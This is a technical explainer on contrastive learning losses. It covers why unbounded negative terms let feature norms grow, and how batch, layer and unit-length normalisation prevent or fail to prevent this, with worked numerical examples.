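# Why contrastive losses need normalised features: unbounded negative terms, batch normalisation and its side effects

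## Contrastive losses and the two ways they can fail

Contrastive learning methods train a neural network to turn inputs such as photographs, sentences or sound clips into lists of numbers, so that related inputs get similar lists and unrelated inputs get different ones. They usually need no human labels. Image classifiers and search systems can then use the lists instead of the raw inputs. Training works by reducing the contrastive loss, a number that measures how far the lists are from that goal.

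A network can lower some contrastive losses just by making its output values larger, while learning little or nothing about the inputs. The usual fix is to normalise the output, meaning to bring it to a standard size, before it enters the loss. The several ways of doing this differ in what else they prevent.

### From a photograph to a loss

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes SimCLR, a method that makes two altered copies of each image, such as a photograph of a dog. It makes each copy by cropping a random patch, resizing it, distorting the colours and blurring the result, with fresh random choices each time. A network called the encoder turns each copy into a vector, and each number in the vector is a feature. A small extra network, the projection head, turns these features into the embedding, which is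 the vector that enters the loss and is 128 numbers long by default. SimCLR discards the projection head after training and keeps the encoder's features.

The two copies of the dog form a positive pair, two inputs that should receive similar embeddings. Each training step uses a batch, a random sample of the training data. A batch of $N$ photographs gives $2N$ altered copies, and for any one positive pair the other $2(N-1)$ copies serve as negatives. With 8,192 photographs in the batch, each positive pair has 16,382 negatives. Nobody checks that the negatives are unrelated, so a photograph of another dog in the same batch also counts as a negative.

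Besides altered copies, a positive pair can be a photograph and its caption, or a stretch of speech and the moment that follows it.

Most contrastive losses have the same skeleton:

$$L \;=\; \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{positive pairs}} a(z, z^{+}) \;+\; \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{negative pairs}} r(z, z^{-})$$

Here $z$ is an embedding, $z^{+}$ its positive partner and $z^{-}$ a negative. The attraction term $a$ falls as a positive pair moves closer together, and the negative term $r$ falls as a negative pair moves apart. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) defines a class of losses with this additive form, in which each pair contributes separately.

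Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006) explained in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping* why a contrastive loss needs a second term, for dissimilar pairs. Their loss for a similar pair is $\tfrac12 D^2$, where $D$ is the distance between the two embeddings. If training used only similar pairs, an encoder that gave every input the same embedding would reach the minimum loss of zero, but it would be useless because a dog and a lorry would get the same embedding. Training wouldn't have to find this solution by chance, because halving every embedding cuts each squared distance to a quarter, so the loss falls steadily as the embeddings shrink towards a single point.

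So Hadsell and her co-workers added a loss for dissimilar pairs, $\tfrac12 \max(0,\, m - D)^2$, where $D$ is the distance between the two points and the margin $m$ is a fixed distance. They compare the losses to a set of springs. Each similar pair is joined by a spring with rest length zero, which always pulls the points together. The spring between a dissimilar pair only pushes, and it stops once the points are $m$ apart. Some later losses don't have such a stopping point, and this causes the problem with feature size.

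### InfoNCE

The most common contrastive loss today is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, named and used for speech, images, text and simulated 3D environments. It poses a multiple-choice question. Given one embedding $z$ and $N$ candidates, of which one is the true partner and $N-1$ are negatives, which is the partner? In the form now usual, the loss for one such question is

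$$\ell \;=\; -\log \frac{\exp\!\big(s(z,z^{+})/\tau\big)}{\exp\!\big(s(z,z^{+})/\tau\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\exp\!\big(s(z,z_j^{-})/\tau\big)}$$

The function $s$ is a similarity score, high for embeddings that resemble each other. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that divides every score. The fraction is a softmax, which turns the $N$ scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true partner, so it is near zero when that probability is near one.

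For example, if the partner scores 0.9, two negatives score 0.1 and −0.2, and $\tau = 0.5$, the three exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 0.67, so the partner's share is 0.76 and the loss is 0.27. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the share above 0.999, because a low temperature exaggerates differences between scores.

The same formula splits into the two terms of the skeleton:

$$\ell \;=\; -\,\frac{s(z,z^{+})}{\tau} \;+\; \log\Big(\exp\!\big(s(z,z^{+})/\tau\big)+\sum_{j}\exp\!\big(s(z,z_j^{-})/\tau\big)\Big)$$

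The first part of InfoNCE is the attraction term, and the second is the negative term, which also includes the positive pair. Unlike in the additive losses of Lee and her co-workers, the negatives in InfoNCE share a logarithm, so the effect of each depends on the others. The exponential gives most of the weight to the negatives closest to $z$.

The formula leaves the choice of $s$ open, and this choice determines whether the size of the features affects the score. One option is the inner product, which multiplies the two embeddings feature by feature and adds up the results. It equals the product of the two embeddings' norms (lengths) and the cosine of the angle between them. The other option is the cosine alone, which ignores length. Van den Oord and colleagues used a version of the inner product with a learned matrix between the two vectors, and nothing in their formula limits how large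 the features may become. Chen and colleagues used the cosine. According to *PACE* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), most current models that embed pictures and text together also use the cosine, which keeps changes in norm from rescaling the scores.

### Collapse and divergence

In complete collapse, the failure that Hadsell and her co-workers described, every input receives the same embedding. InfoNCE penalises this. If all embeddings coincide, all $N$ candidates score the same, the partner's share is $1/N$ and the loss is $\log N$, the same as for uniform guessing. In the small case above, that is 1.10 instead of 0.27. In this sense, the negative term prevents complete collapse, as *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) puts it. The paper distinguishes complete collapse from dimensional collapse, a milder failure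 in which the embeddings still differ but only along a few directions.

In divergence, the embeddings stay distinct, but their norms grow without limit as training continues. For InfoNCE with inner products, multiplying every embedding by 3 multiplies every score by 9, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 9. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, point out that without a constraint on the norm, scaling up all the features can make the softmax arbitrarily sharp. This lowers the loss wherever the true partner already has the top score, but it doesn't change the angles between embeddings or the order of each embedding's neighbours. InfoNCE can't fall below zero, but some other contrastive losses have no lower bound, so growing norms can decrease them indefinitely.

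Engineers also say that a run "diverges" when its loss suddenly shoots up. But when the features diverge, the loss can fall smoothly the whole time, so the training curve may look healthy.

Fixing one failure does not necessarily fix the other. Negative pairs are the standard remedy for collapse, but they also let the loss fall as embeddings grow, because a push with no stopping point keeps acting however far apart two embeddings already are. Forcing every embedding to have length one prevents growth in what enters the loss, but the embeddings can still collapse to a single point on the sphere. *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) states that InfoNCE with cosine similarity has infinitely many stationary points at which all embeddings are equal or lie on one line. The gradient is zero at these points, so it gives training no direction in which to move.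 The result does not establish whether training ever reaches such a point. A penalty on length alone would be an even worse guard against collapse, since its minimum is the zero vector for every input.

Collapse gets most of the attention in the research literature. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026), a review of learning without labels, calls avoiding it a central challenge. Theoretical analyses often rule out growth from the start by assuming that embeddings have length one, as Lee and colleagues and *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) do. *Calibrating and Improving Graph Contrastive Learning* (2021) is an exception. It studies networks that embed the nodes of a graph and attributes failures to large and very uneven norms, a problem that evidence about collapse does not address.

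Since a falling loss can mean better features or merely larger ones, researchers evaluate the features in other ways. In linear evaluation, they freeze the trained network, train a linear classifier on its features using labelled examples, and report the classifier's accuracy on new data. In nearest-neighbour evaluation, they give each test input the most common label among the labelled examples whose features are closest to its own. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) treats nearest-neighbour evaluation as standard.

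### Three ways to normalise

"Normalised features" can mean at least three things, which are easier to tell apart if we treat the batch as a table. The table has $b$ rows, one for each input, and $d$ columns, one for each feature, and $x_{ik}$ is the number in row $i$ and column $k$.

Batch normalisation (BN) works down the columns. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to speed up the training of deep networks, with no thought of contrastive losses. For each feature it takes the mean and variance over the batch, then standardises:

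$$\mu_k=\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}x_{ik},\qquad \sigma_k^2=\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}(x_{ik}-\mu_k)^2,\qquad y_{ik}=\gamma_k\,\frac{x_{ik}-\mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_k$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when a feature has the same value for the whole batch. The network learns the scale $\gamma_k$ and shift $\beta_k$. During training, the output for one input depends on the other inputs in its batch. After training, fixed averages replace the batch statistics, which removes this dependence. BN normalises each feature separately, so it does not remove correlations between features. Ioffe and Szegedy considered whitening, which does remove them, but decided that it required too much computation.

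Layer normalisation works along the rows. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, kept the arithmetic and changed what it averages over:

$$\mu_i=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}x_{ik},\qquad \sigma_i^2=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}(x_{ik}-\mu_i)^2,\qquad y_{ik}=\gamma_k\,\frac{x_{ik}-\mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_k$$

The original formula has no $\epsilon$, but later accounts such as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) include it, with a typical value of $10^{-6}$. The method computes the mean and variance separately for each input, so it works with a batch of one and does the same thing in training and inference.

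Unit-length normalisation also works along the rows, and it is the simplest of the three. It subtracts nothing, learns nothing and divides each embedding by its norm:

$$y_{ik}=\frac{x_{ik}}{\sqrt{\sum_{l=1}^{d}x_{il}^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is just the inner product after this step.

Here are three inputs with two features each, and what becomes of them (with $\epsilon = 0$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$):

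| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Batch normalisation | Layer normalisation | Unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | (−0.71, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B | 6 | 8 | (1.41, 1.22) | (−1, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| C | 3 | 0 | (−0.71, −1.22) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |

Follow the 3 in the top left corner. Batch normalisation compares it with the rest of its column, 3, 6 and 3, whose mean is 4 and variance 2. Layer normalisation compares it with its row, 3 and 4, with mean 3.5 and variance 0.25. Unit-length normalisation uses the row as well, but adds up squares: 9 plus 16 is 25, so the length is 5. (Two features are too few for layer normalisation to be of any use. Every row whose two entries differ comes out as −1 and 1 in some order.)

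Row B is row A doubled. Both row-wise methods remove that difference, while batch normalisation keeps it. Ba and colleagues note in their comparison of methods that rescaling a single training case changes the output of batch normalisation but not that of layer normalisation. Doubling every number in the table changes none of the three outputs. This second property is the one that helps against divergence, because enlarging all the features at once no longer affects the loss.

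It holds only for the standardised values, before the layer applies its learned scale and shift. Ioffe and Szegedy included the scale $\gamma_k$ and shift $\beta_k$ so that a layer could undo its normalisation where that helped. Setting $\gamma_k$ to the standard deviation and $\beta_k$ to the mean restores the original values. Training can enlarge $\gamma_k$ like any other weight, so the embeddings can still grow if a batch or layer normalisation with a free scale is the last step before an inner-product loss.

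## When a loss can be lowered for ever by enlarging the features

Some losses can be lowered just by enlarging the embeddings. We can test a loss for this by multiplying all the embeddings in one batch by the same number $c$ and tracking the loss as $c$ grows. Scaling leaves each embedding's neighbours in the same order, so a nearest-neighbour classifier gives the same answers at $c = 1{,}000$ as at $c = 1$. If the loss falls as $c$ grows, it falls without any improvement in the embeddings.

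Some contrastive losses fall without limit under this test. Others fall towards a lowest value that they reach only at infinity. There are also losses with flat directions, along which the network's outputs can drift without changing the loss at all. (Losses with a margin, or with a squared penalty on the scores of negative pairs, stop rewarding growth at some point and so pass the test.)

### Subtracting distances

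The most direct way to ask for related inputs close together and unrelated inputs far apart is to subtract one average squared distance from another:

$$L=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{positive pairs}}\|z-z^{+}\|^2\;-\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{negative pairs}}\|z-z^{-}\|^2$$

Multiplying every embedding by $c$ multiplies every squared distance by $c^2$, so the loss $L$ becomes $c^2L$. If negative pairs are farther apart on average than positive pairs, $L$ is negative, and a large enough $c$ takes the loss below any given number. If positive pairs are farther apart, $L$ is positive and the loss is lowest at $c = 0$, which is complete collapse. Divergence is more likely than collapse because two crops of one photograph usually have more in common than two different photographs.

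The loss can also be the mean inner product of negative pairs minus the mean inner product of positive pairs. Scaling the features by $c$ multiplies this loss by $c^2$, so it too is unbounded below whenever positive pairs have the higher mean.

*Understanding Deep Contrastive Learning via Coordinate-wise Optimization* (Tian, 2022) places the subtraction of distances in a family of losses that also contains InfoNCE. Each loss in the family applies two increasing functions to the differences between positive and negative squared distances, and linear functions give the plain subtraction. Tian also proves that the gradient of any loss in the family equals the gradient of a weighted subtraction, with one weight per pair, computed from the current embeddings and then held fixed. A single step of InfoNCE training is therefore also a step on a weighted difference of squared distances, and the weights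 determine whether the loss can decrease without limit.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose each input has two independent features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with mean zero and variance 1. Altering the input changes $x_1$ much less than $x_2$. Between two altered copies of the same input, the difference in $x_1$ has variance 0.1 and the difference in $x_2$ has variance 0.9. The encoder outputs a single number, $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$.

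For two unrelated inputs, the difference in each feature has variance 2, so the mean squared distance of negative pairs is $2w_1^2 + 2w_2^2$. For positive pairs it is $0.1w_1^2 + 0.9w_2^2$. The loss is therefore

$$L = (0.1-2)\,w_1^2 + (0.9-2)\,w_2^2 = -1.9\,w_1^2 - 1.1\,w_2^2$$

The inner-product version gives exactly half of this, $-0.95w_1^2 - 0.55w_2^2$, where 0.95 and 0.55 are the correlations between the two copies.

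A good encoder should rely on the first feature, and for weights of any fixed length the loss is indeed lowest when $w_2 = 0$. Gradient descent does head that way. The slope of the loss in $w_1$ is $-3.8w_1$, so at a learning rate of 0.1 each step adds $0.38w_1$, which multiplies $w_1$ by 1.38. The same sum for $w_2$ gives a factor of 1.22. Starting from $w_1 = w_2 = 1$:

| Step | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Loss | Loss with the weights scaled back to their first length | Positive distance ÷ negative distance |
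|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −3.0 | −3.00 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.7 | −55.6 | −3.44 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 25.0 | 7.3 | −1,251 | −3.67 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 627 | 53 | −751,000 | −3.79 | 0.05 |

After ten steps $w_1$ is about 25 times larger. The encoder has also improved. The last column, which compares mean squared distances and doesn't depend on size, has dropped from 0.25 to 0.08, and its lowest possible value is 0.05. But the better direction accounts for only 0.67 of the 1,248 drop in the loss, and the increase in size accounts for the rest.

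Power iteration, a standard method for finding the dominant direction of a matrix, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and divides the result by its length. Gradient descent on this loss does the same thing without the division. Leaving out the division doesn't affect the direction, because the ratio $w_2/w_1$ shrinks by a factor of 0.88 per step either way. Batch normalisation of $z$ would hold its variance at one and leave only the direction to learn.

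In exact arithmetic, one could let the weights grow and divide by their length at the end. On a computer, however, the loss takes fewer than 140 steps to exceed in magnitude the largest number in the usual 32-bit format, about $3.4\times10^{38}$. If two layers in sequence set the size of $z$, the problem is worse because the growth of each layer's weights speeds up the growth of the other's. In the limit of very small steps, the weights then reach infinity in a finite amount of training.

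Tian's analysis of deep linear networks agrees with the small example. He notes that without constraints, the norms of the weight matrices "will go to infinity". If the rows of the overall weight matrix must have length one and be perpendicular to each other, the same objective (with the pair weights held fixed) becomes principal component analysis, the classical method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Unlike in the classical version, a direction in which positive pairs differ more than negative pairs counts against the objective, so an encoder should avoid it.

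### Why InfoNCE has a floor

InfoNCE behaves better, and the reason is visible once the formula is rearranged. Write $m_j = s(z,z^{+}) - s(z,z_j^{-})$ for the partner's lead over negative $j$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the positive pair's exponential, and then scaling every embedding by $c$ with inner products as scores, gives

$$\ell(c)=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j}\exp\!\big(-c^2m_j/\tau\big)\Big)$$

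*Bridging Mini-Batch and Asymptotic Analysis in Contrastive Learning* (Koromilas, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2024) also uses the form with $c = 1$. The 1 is the positive pair's term divided by itself. The other terms are exponentials, which are never negative, so the loss can't fall below $\log 1 = 0$.

If the partner scores higher than every negative, each exponential shrinks towards zero as $c$ grows, so the loss keeps falling towards zero and no finite $c$ minimises it. If even one negative scores higher than the partner, its exponential grows instead, and the loss eventually rises in proportion to $c^2$. In a batch where this happens for some partners, the average loss is therefore lowest at a finite $c$. Once the network ranks every training pair correctly, as a large network on a small dataset may well do, enlarging the features always lowers the loss.

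With raw inner products, that condition can fail even when a positive pair coincides exactly. In the three-row table of the previous section, input A had features (3, 4) and input B had (6, 8). If A's partner has the same embedding as A, it scores 25 with A, but B scores 50, and B's score remains higher at every value of $c$. Relative lengths therefore matter under an inner product, and *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) accordingly treats length as something that the network can learn to use. The common factor $c$, by contrast, carries no information about the inputs.

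*On the Surrogate Gap between Contrastive and Supervised Losses* (2021) gives a lower bound for a supervised softmax loss that uses the mean embedding of each class as its classifier. With $C$ classes and embeddings of length at most $R$, the loss can't fall below $\ln(1+(C-1)e^{-2R^2})$, which approaches zero as $R$ grows. For ten classes, this bound is 0.80 at $R = 1$, 0.003 at $R = 2$ and about 0.0000001 at $R = 3$, so most of the possible reduction beyond $R = 1$ comes from increasing $R$ to 2.

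The gradient that enlarges the features fades just as quickly. Li and colleagues separated the InfoNCE gradient into parts that change an embedding's direction and length. When all candidates have the same norm, training lengthens an embedding if its cosine with the partner exceeds the softmax-weighted average cosine over all candidates, including the partner, and shortens it otherwise. Once the partner holds nearly all the weight, the two quantities are almost equal and the length gradient vanishes. If every lead equals $m$ and training adjusts only $c$, the slope of the loss is proportional to $c\exp(-c^2m/\tau)$, and $c^2$ grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. In the two-feature example, by contrast, the weights grew by a fixed percentage at every step. Training with raw InfoNCE can therefore end with ordinary feature norms even when the loss has no optimal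 feature size.

### Taking the positive pair out of the denominator

The floor depends entirely on that 1, and one well-known variant removes it. Yeh, Hong and colleagues, in *Decoupled Contrastive Learning*, leave the positive pair out of the denominator:

$$\ell_{\text{DC}}=-\frac{s(z,z^{+})}{\tau}+\log\sum_j\exp\!\big(s(z,z_j^{-})/\tau\big)=\log\sum_j\exp\!\big(-m_j/\tau\big)$$

If every lead is positive and the scores are raw inner products, the sum goes to zero as the embeddings grow, so its logarithm goes to minus infinity. When the embeddings are scaled by a large $c$, the loss is roughly $-c^2$ times the smallest lead, divided by $\tau$. Tian covers both versions with a single formula that replaces the 1 with a constant $\epsilon$. The lower bound is then proportional to $\log\epsilon$, which is zero for $\epsilon = 1$ and minus infinity for $\epsilon = 0$.

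The small example from the previous section shows the difference. The partner scored 0.9, the two negatives scored 0.1 and −0.2, and the temperature was 0.5. In the last column, the partner and the first negative have swapped scores, so the partner ranks second.

| $c$ | Inner products subtracted | Decoupled loss | InfoNCE, partner first | InfoNCE, partner second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.95 | −1.16 | 0.27 | 1.87 |
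| 2 | −3.80 | −6.31 | 0.0018 | 6.40 |
| 3 | −8.55 | −14.40 | 0.0000006 | 14.40 |

Yeh and colleagues removed the positive pair from the denominator to eliminate a multiplier in the gradient, a reason unrelated to feature size. They show that the whole InfoNCE gradient for one question is multiplied by one minus the positive's share of the softmax. An easy positive makes this multiplier small, which also weakens the signal from informative negatives. Distant negatives likewise weaken the signal from an informative positive. The effect is strongest in small batches, because having few negatives makes the question easy.

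The same multiplier slows the growth of raw InfoNCE. In the table it is 0.24 at $c = 1$ and 0.0018 at $c = 2$. In Tian's terms it is the sum of the pair weights for one input, which the decoupled loss fixes at one. Yeh and colleagues removed this multiplier, which was safe only because they also divide every embedding by its length. The cosines then lie between −1 and 1, so their loss can't go below $-2/\tau$ plus the logarithm of the number of negatives. At their settings of $\tau = 0.1$ and 256 images per batch, that bound is about −13.8.

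With that protection, the change improves accuracy. Yeh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet for 200 epochs and judged it by linear evaluation. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 61.5% at batch size 32 and from 61.8% to 65.9% at batch size 256. At 1,024 it rose by only one percentage point, as one would expect if the multiplier does harm mainly in small batches.

Koromilas and colleagues prove that on the unit sphere, InfoNCE, SimCLR's version of it and the decoupled loss all have the same minima if the number of images in the batch is at most one more than the number of embedding dimensions. Leaving the positive pair out of the denominator therefore doesn't change the best solution. At these minima, positive pairs coincide and different images are all equally far apart. The missing 1 removes the loss's lower bound only when feature lengths are unconstrained.

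### Outputs that drift at no cost

A softmax depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same amount to all $N$ scores in one InfoNCE question leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not constrain their overall level.

When separate encoders produce the embeddings, such as one for pictures and one for captions, this freedom extends to the features. Multiplying all picture embeddings by ten and dividing all caption embeddings by ten leaves every inner product unchanged. If the loss only compares captions for a given picture, adding a fixed vector to every caption embedding also leaves the loss unchanged, because it shifts all of that picture's scores equally. Unlike the growth in the two-feature example, these changes do not lower the loss, but nothing in the loss reverses them either.

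The missing level matters when a method uses the scores themselves. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains an agent to choose the action whose score with a desired future state is highest. InfoNCE determines the optimal score only up to an arbitrary added term, which may depend on the current state and the action. The highest-scoring action therefore may not be the one most likely to reach the goal, so the method adds a penalty to remove this arbitrary term.

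Choi and Lee (2020) observed this drift in *Combating the Instability of Mutual Information-based Losses via Regularization*, where they trained a network to score pairs of symbols. A positive pair was the same symbol twice. One of their losses was the Donsker–Varadhan loss, which is used to estimate mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Training with this loss maximises the average score for positive pairs minus the logarithm of the average exponentiated score over random pairs. Apart from a constant, it is the decoupled loss with all the negatives of a batch pooled. At a batch size of 100, the loss settled but its two terms kept drifting in parallel, because adding a constant to every score raises both terms by the same amount and leaves their difference unchanged.

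At a batch size of 32, the estimates diverged rather than drifted, both for the Donsker–Varadhan loss and for NWJ (after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan), a related loss without the logarithm. With NWJ, the network's outputs exploded too. Choi and Lee attribute this to the scores of mismatched pairs. The loss pushes a matching pair's score up, but also down when that pair appears by chance among the random pairs. It only pushes the scores of mismatched pairs down, so they fall without limit. Smaller batches contain fewer chance matches to stabilise the scores. The experiment concerns scores that a network computes from both inputs together, not the lengths of embeddings, but the one-sided push is the same.

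### Gaussian embeddings

The argument so far has varied only the common scale of the features. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) lets us follow each direction of the embedding space separately. It starts from InfoNCE with negative squared distances as scores, multiplied by an inverse temperature $t$, and does not constrain embeddings to unit length.

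Their analysis builds on a limit that Wang and Isola derived. With $M$ negatives, InfoNCE minus $\log M$ approaches a fixed expression as $M$ grows. InfoNCE can't go below zero, so the shifted loss can't go below $-\log M$. This lower bound is −9.7 for the 16,382 negatives of a large SimCLR batch, and it goes to $-\infty$ as $M$ goes to infinity.

In this limit the negative term is the average logarithm of a sum of bell curves, one centred on each embedding. Such a sum is a blurred picture of how the embeddings are distributed. If the embeddings themselves follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the blurred version is also Gaussian, with covariance $\Sigma+\epsilon I$ and $\epsilon = 1/(2t)$, and the average has a closed form. Up to a constant, the loss becomes

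$$L = t\,\operatorname{mean}\|z-z^{+}\|^2-\tfrac12\log\det(\Sigma+\epsilon I)-\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma(\Sigma+\epsilon I)^{-1}\big)$$

The first part is the cost of alignment. The determinant measures the volume that the embeddings occupy, so the second part rewards spreading out. The trace is a minor correction that can never contribute more than one half per dimension. If $P_k$ is the variance of the embeddings along principal direction $k$, the negative term is

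$$-\tfrac12\sum_k\Big[\log(P_k+\epsilon)+\frac{P_k}{P_k+\epsilon}\Big]$$

Raising any $P_k$ lowers it, and the logarithm has no upper limit, so the negative term falls without limit as variance grows.

Torralba and Weiss therefore fix the average squared norm of the centred embeddings at one. Under that constraint, the negative term is lowest when the embedding is white, with equal variance in every direction. Each further unit of variance in a direction lowers the term by less than the one before, so moving some variance from a high-variance direction to a low-variance one always lowers the term. With two directions, a total variance of 2 and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the term is −1.07 for an even split and −0.66 for a split of 1.9 to 0.1.

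What happens if nobody fixes the size, but the alignment cost stays in? Let $\lambda_k$ be the mean squared difference between two copies of an input along direction $k$, measured when the variance there is 1. In the two-feature example the values were 0.1 and 0.9. At variance $P_k$ the alignment cost is $t\lambda_kP_k$. Dividing the loss for one direction by $t$ and differentiating with respect to $P_k$ gives the slope

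$$\lambda_k-r-r^2,\qquad r=\frac{\epsilon}{P_k+\epsilon}$$

Here $r$ falls from 1 to 0 as the variance goes from zero to infinity. If $\lambda_k$ is positive, the slope ends up positive, because $r + r^2$ shrinks to nothing while $\lambda_k$ stays. The loss must then have a minimum at a finite variance. If $\lambda_k$ is zero, the slope is negative everywhere, and more variance always helps. (At $\lambda_k = 2$ or above, two copies differ as much as two strangers, and the best variance is zero.) Solving for the point where the slope vanishes gives:

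| Alignment cost $\lambda$ | Best variance |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 $\epsilon$ |
| 0.1 | 9.9 $\epsilon$ |
| 0.01 | 100 $\epsilon$ |
| 0 | none, the loss falls for ever |

When $\lambda$ is small, the best variance is close to $\epsilon/\lambda$. The two features that sent the plain subtraction to minus infinity therefore get finite variances here, provided that the embedding has a direction for each. But the variance is still very large along any direction where copies agree almost perfectly, so the finite optimum does little to limit the features of an encoder that has learned its task well.

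Torralba and Weiss construct encoders that map altered copies of an image to exactly the same embedding. Shifting an image with wrap-around at the edges leaves the strength of each spatial frequency unchanged. Changing the brightness affects only the zero frequency, and a filter that removes high frequencies leaves the low ones unchanged. An encoder that measures the strength of a few low, nonzero frequencies therefore gives identical embeddings to copies made in these ways, and different embeddings to different images. With unlimited negatives, enlarging these embeddings can always lower the unconstrained loss further.

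The best embedding is only partly white when the total size is fixed and the alignment loss is included. Torralba and Weiss compute it by adding variance in small increments, each to the direction where it lowers the loss most. Directions where variance raises the alignment loss least receive it first, and the available variance typically runs out before the directions where it raises that loss most receive any. Limiting the overall size prevents divergence but doesn't make the encoder use all its dimensions.

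The result depends on the Gaussian assumption, though not heavily in practice, since a ResNet-18 trained on the small images of CIFAR-10 reached nearly the same accuracy with this loss as with InfoNCE. It depends more on the use of distances. With raw inner products, mean-zero Gaussian embeddings and unlimited negatives, the loss along a direction where copies have correlation $\rho$ is $-\rho P/\tau+P^2/(2\tau^2)$, which is smallest at a finite variance, $P = \rho\tau$, even for perfect copies. A Gaussian cloud always contains some longer embedding in nearly the same direction as $z$, and this embedding has a larger inner product with $z$ than the partner does, just as B beat A. With distances, no negative can be closer to $z$ than a partner that coincides with it.

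### Reported cases of divergence

Few published accounts describe contrastive training that diverged. *Self-supervised Representation Learning with Relative Predictive Coding* (Tsai, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest one. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the SimCLR manner with four different losses, all without unit-length normalisation. The Donsker–Varadhan and NWJ losses "soon explode to NaN" (not a number), while InfoNCE and their own loss, which penalises large scores, stayed stable. They had divided all scores by a temperature of 128, which is equivalent to shrinking every embedding about elevenfold. If embeddings grow by a steady percentage, this delays the explosion only briefly.

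These results fit the scaling argument, since the two losses without the positive pair in the denominator diverged and the loss with a lower bound did not. When embeddings were scaled to unit length, the two losses that had diverged also trained well on CIFAR-10, reaching final accuracies of 91.1% and 90.5%, compared with 91.1% for InfoNCE.

Growing features may not fully explain the instability, however. Tsai and colleagues plotted the losses but not the embedding norms, and they blame the high variance of averages over exponentials. A few extreme scores can dominate such an average whether or not the features are growing. Growing norms also can't be the whole explanation on ImageNet, where they left out both losses because of numerical instability even though their settings specify unit-length normalisation for every loss but their own.

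Raw inner products can also cause problems milder than divergence. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained models that embed text and images together, training on raw inner products gave lower scores than training on cosines. The loss also spiked repeatedly late in the run, though it did not diverge. They found that embeddings of similar length had bunched together in direction and that random pairs had become too similar, which is closer to dimensional collapse than to divergence. Training with cosines first and then switching to raw inner products outperformed strong baselines, so features can work without normalisation once their directions are well arranged.

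*Learning Representations by Maximizing Mutual Information Across Views* (2019) used raw inner products on ImageNet and reported only "occasional instability" with larger models, which it treated with a penalty on the scores and a soft limit on their range. The shortage of worse reports is not strong evidence that divergence is rare, because SimCLR and most later methods scale embeddings to unit length, so few published runs have let the features grow.

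## Batch normalisation of each feature as a constraint

SimCLR stops its embeddings from growing by scaling each one to unit length. Batch normalisation (BN) instead fixes the spread of each feature over the batch, which also removes the reward for larger features. For now, BN means only the standardising step, applied directly before the loss, with no learned scale or shift and with $\epsilon = 0$.

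Take a single feature with values $h_1,\dots,h_B$ in a batch of $B$ inputs, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. BN turns each value into $u_i=(h_i-\mu)/\sigma$. If the encoder multiplies the feature by a positive number $c$ and adds a constant $s$, the mean becomes $c\mu+s$ and the standard deviation becomes $c\sigma$, so

$$\frac{(c\,h_i+s)-(c\mu+s)}{c\,\sigma}=\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}=u_i$$

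The loss receives the same numbers as before, so its value can't change, whatever its formula. Each feature can have its own $c$ and $s$, which makes this result stronger than the scaling test of the previous section, where one number multiplied every feature. The only exception is a feature with the same value for the whole batch, because then $\sigma$ is zero and the division fails.

### A fixed total size

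Across a batch of $B$ inputs, the normalised values of each feature add up to zero and their squares add up to $B$. If each embedding $z_i$ has $D$ features, the squared norms in the batch therefore add up to $B\cdot D$, an average of $D$ per embedding. In the three-input table of the first section, the squared norms after BN are 0.5, 3.5 and 2, which add up to 6, or three inputs times two features.

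BN fixes only the average squared norm across the batch, so single embeddings can be much longer. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) identifies the extreme case for one feature, in which one input differs from the rest and all the others coincide. That input then has the value $\sqrt{B-1}$, about 16 in a batch of 256. If this happened to the same input in all 128 features, its embedding would have a squared norm of 32,640, the maximum BN allows at this batch size, compared with an average of 128.

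Batch normalisation (BN) also limits losses built on inner products. Suppose the batch contains $B$ photographs with two altered copies each, and BN normalises the first copies and the second copies separately. For each feature, the mean product of the two copies' values is their correlation, which can't exceed 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The mean inner product of positive pairs, $p$, is the sum of these correlations over the $D$ features, so it is at most $D$, and it reaches $D$ only if both copies of every photograph get the same embedding.

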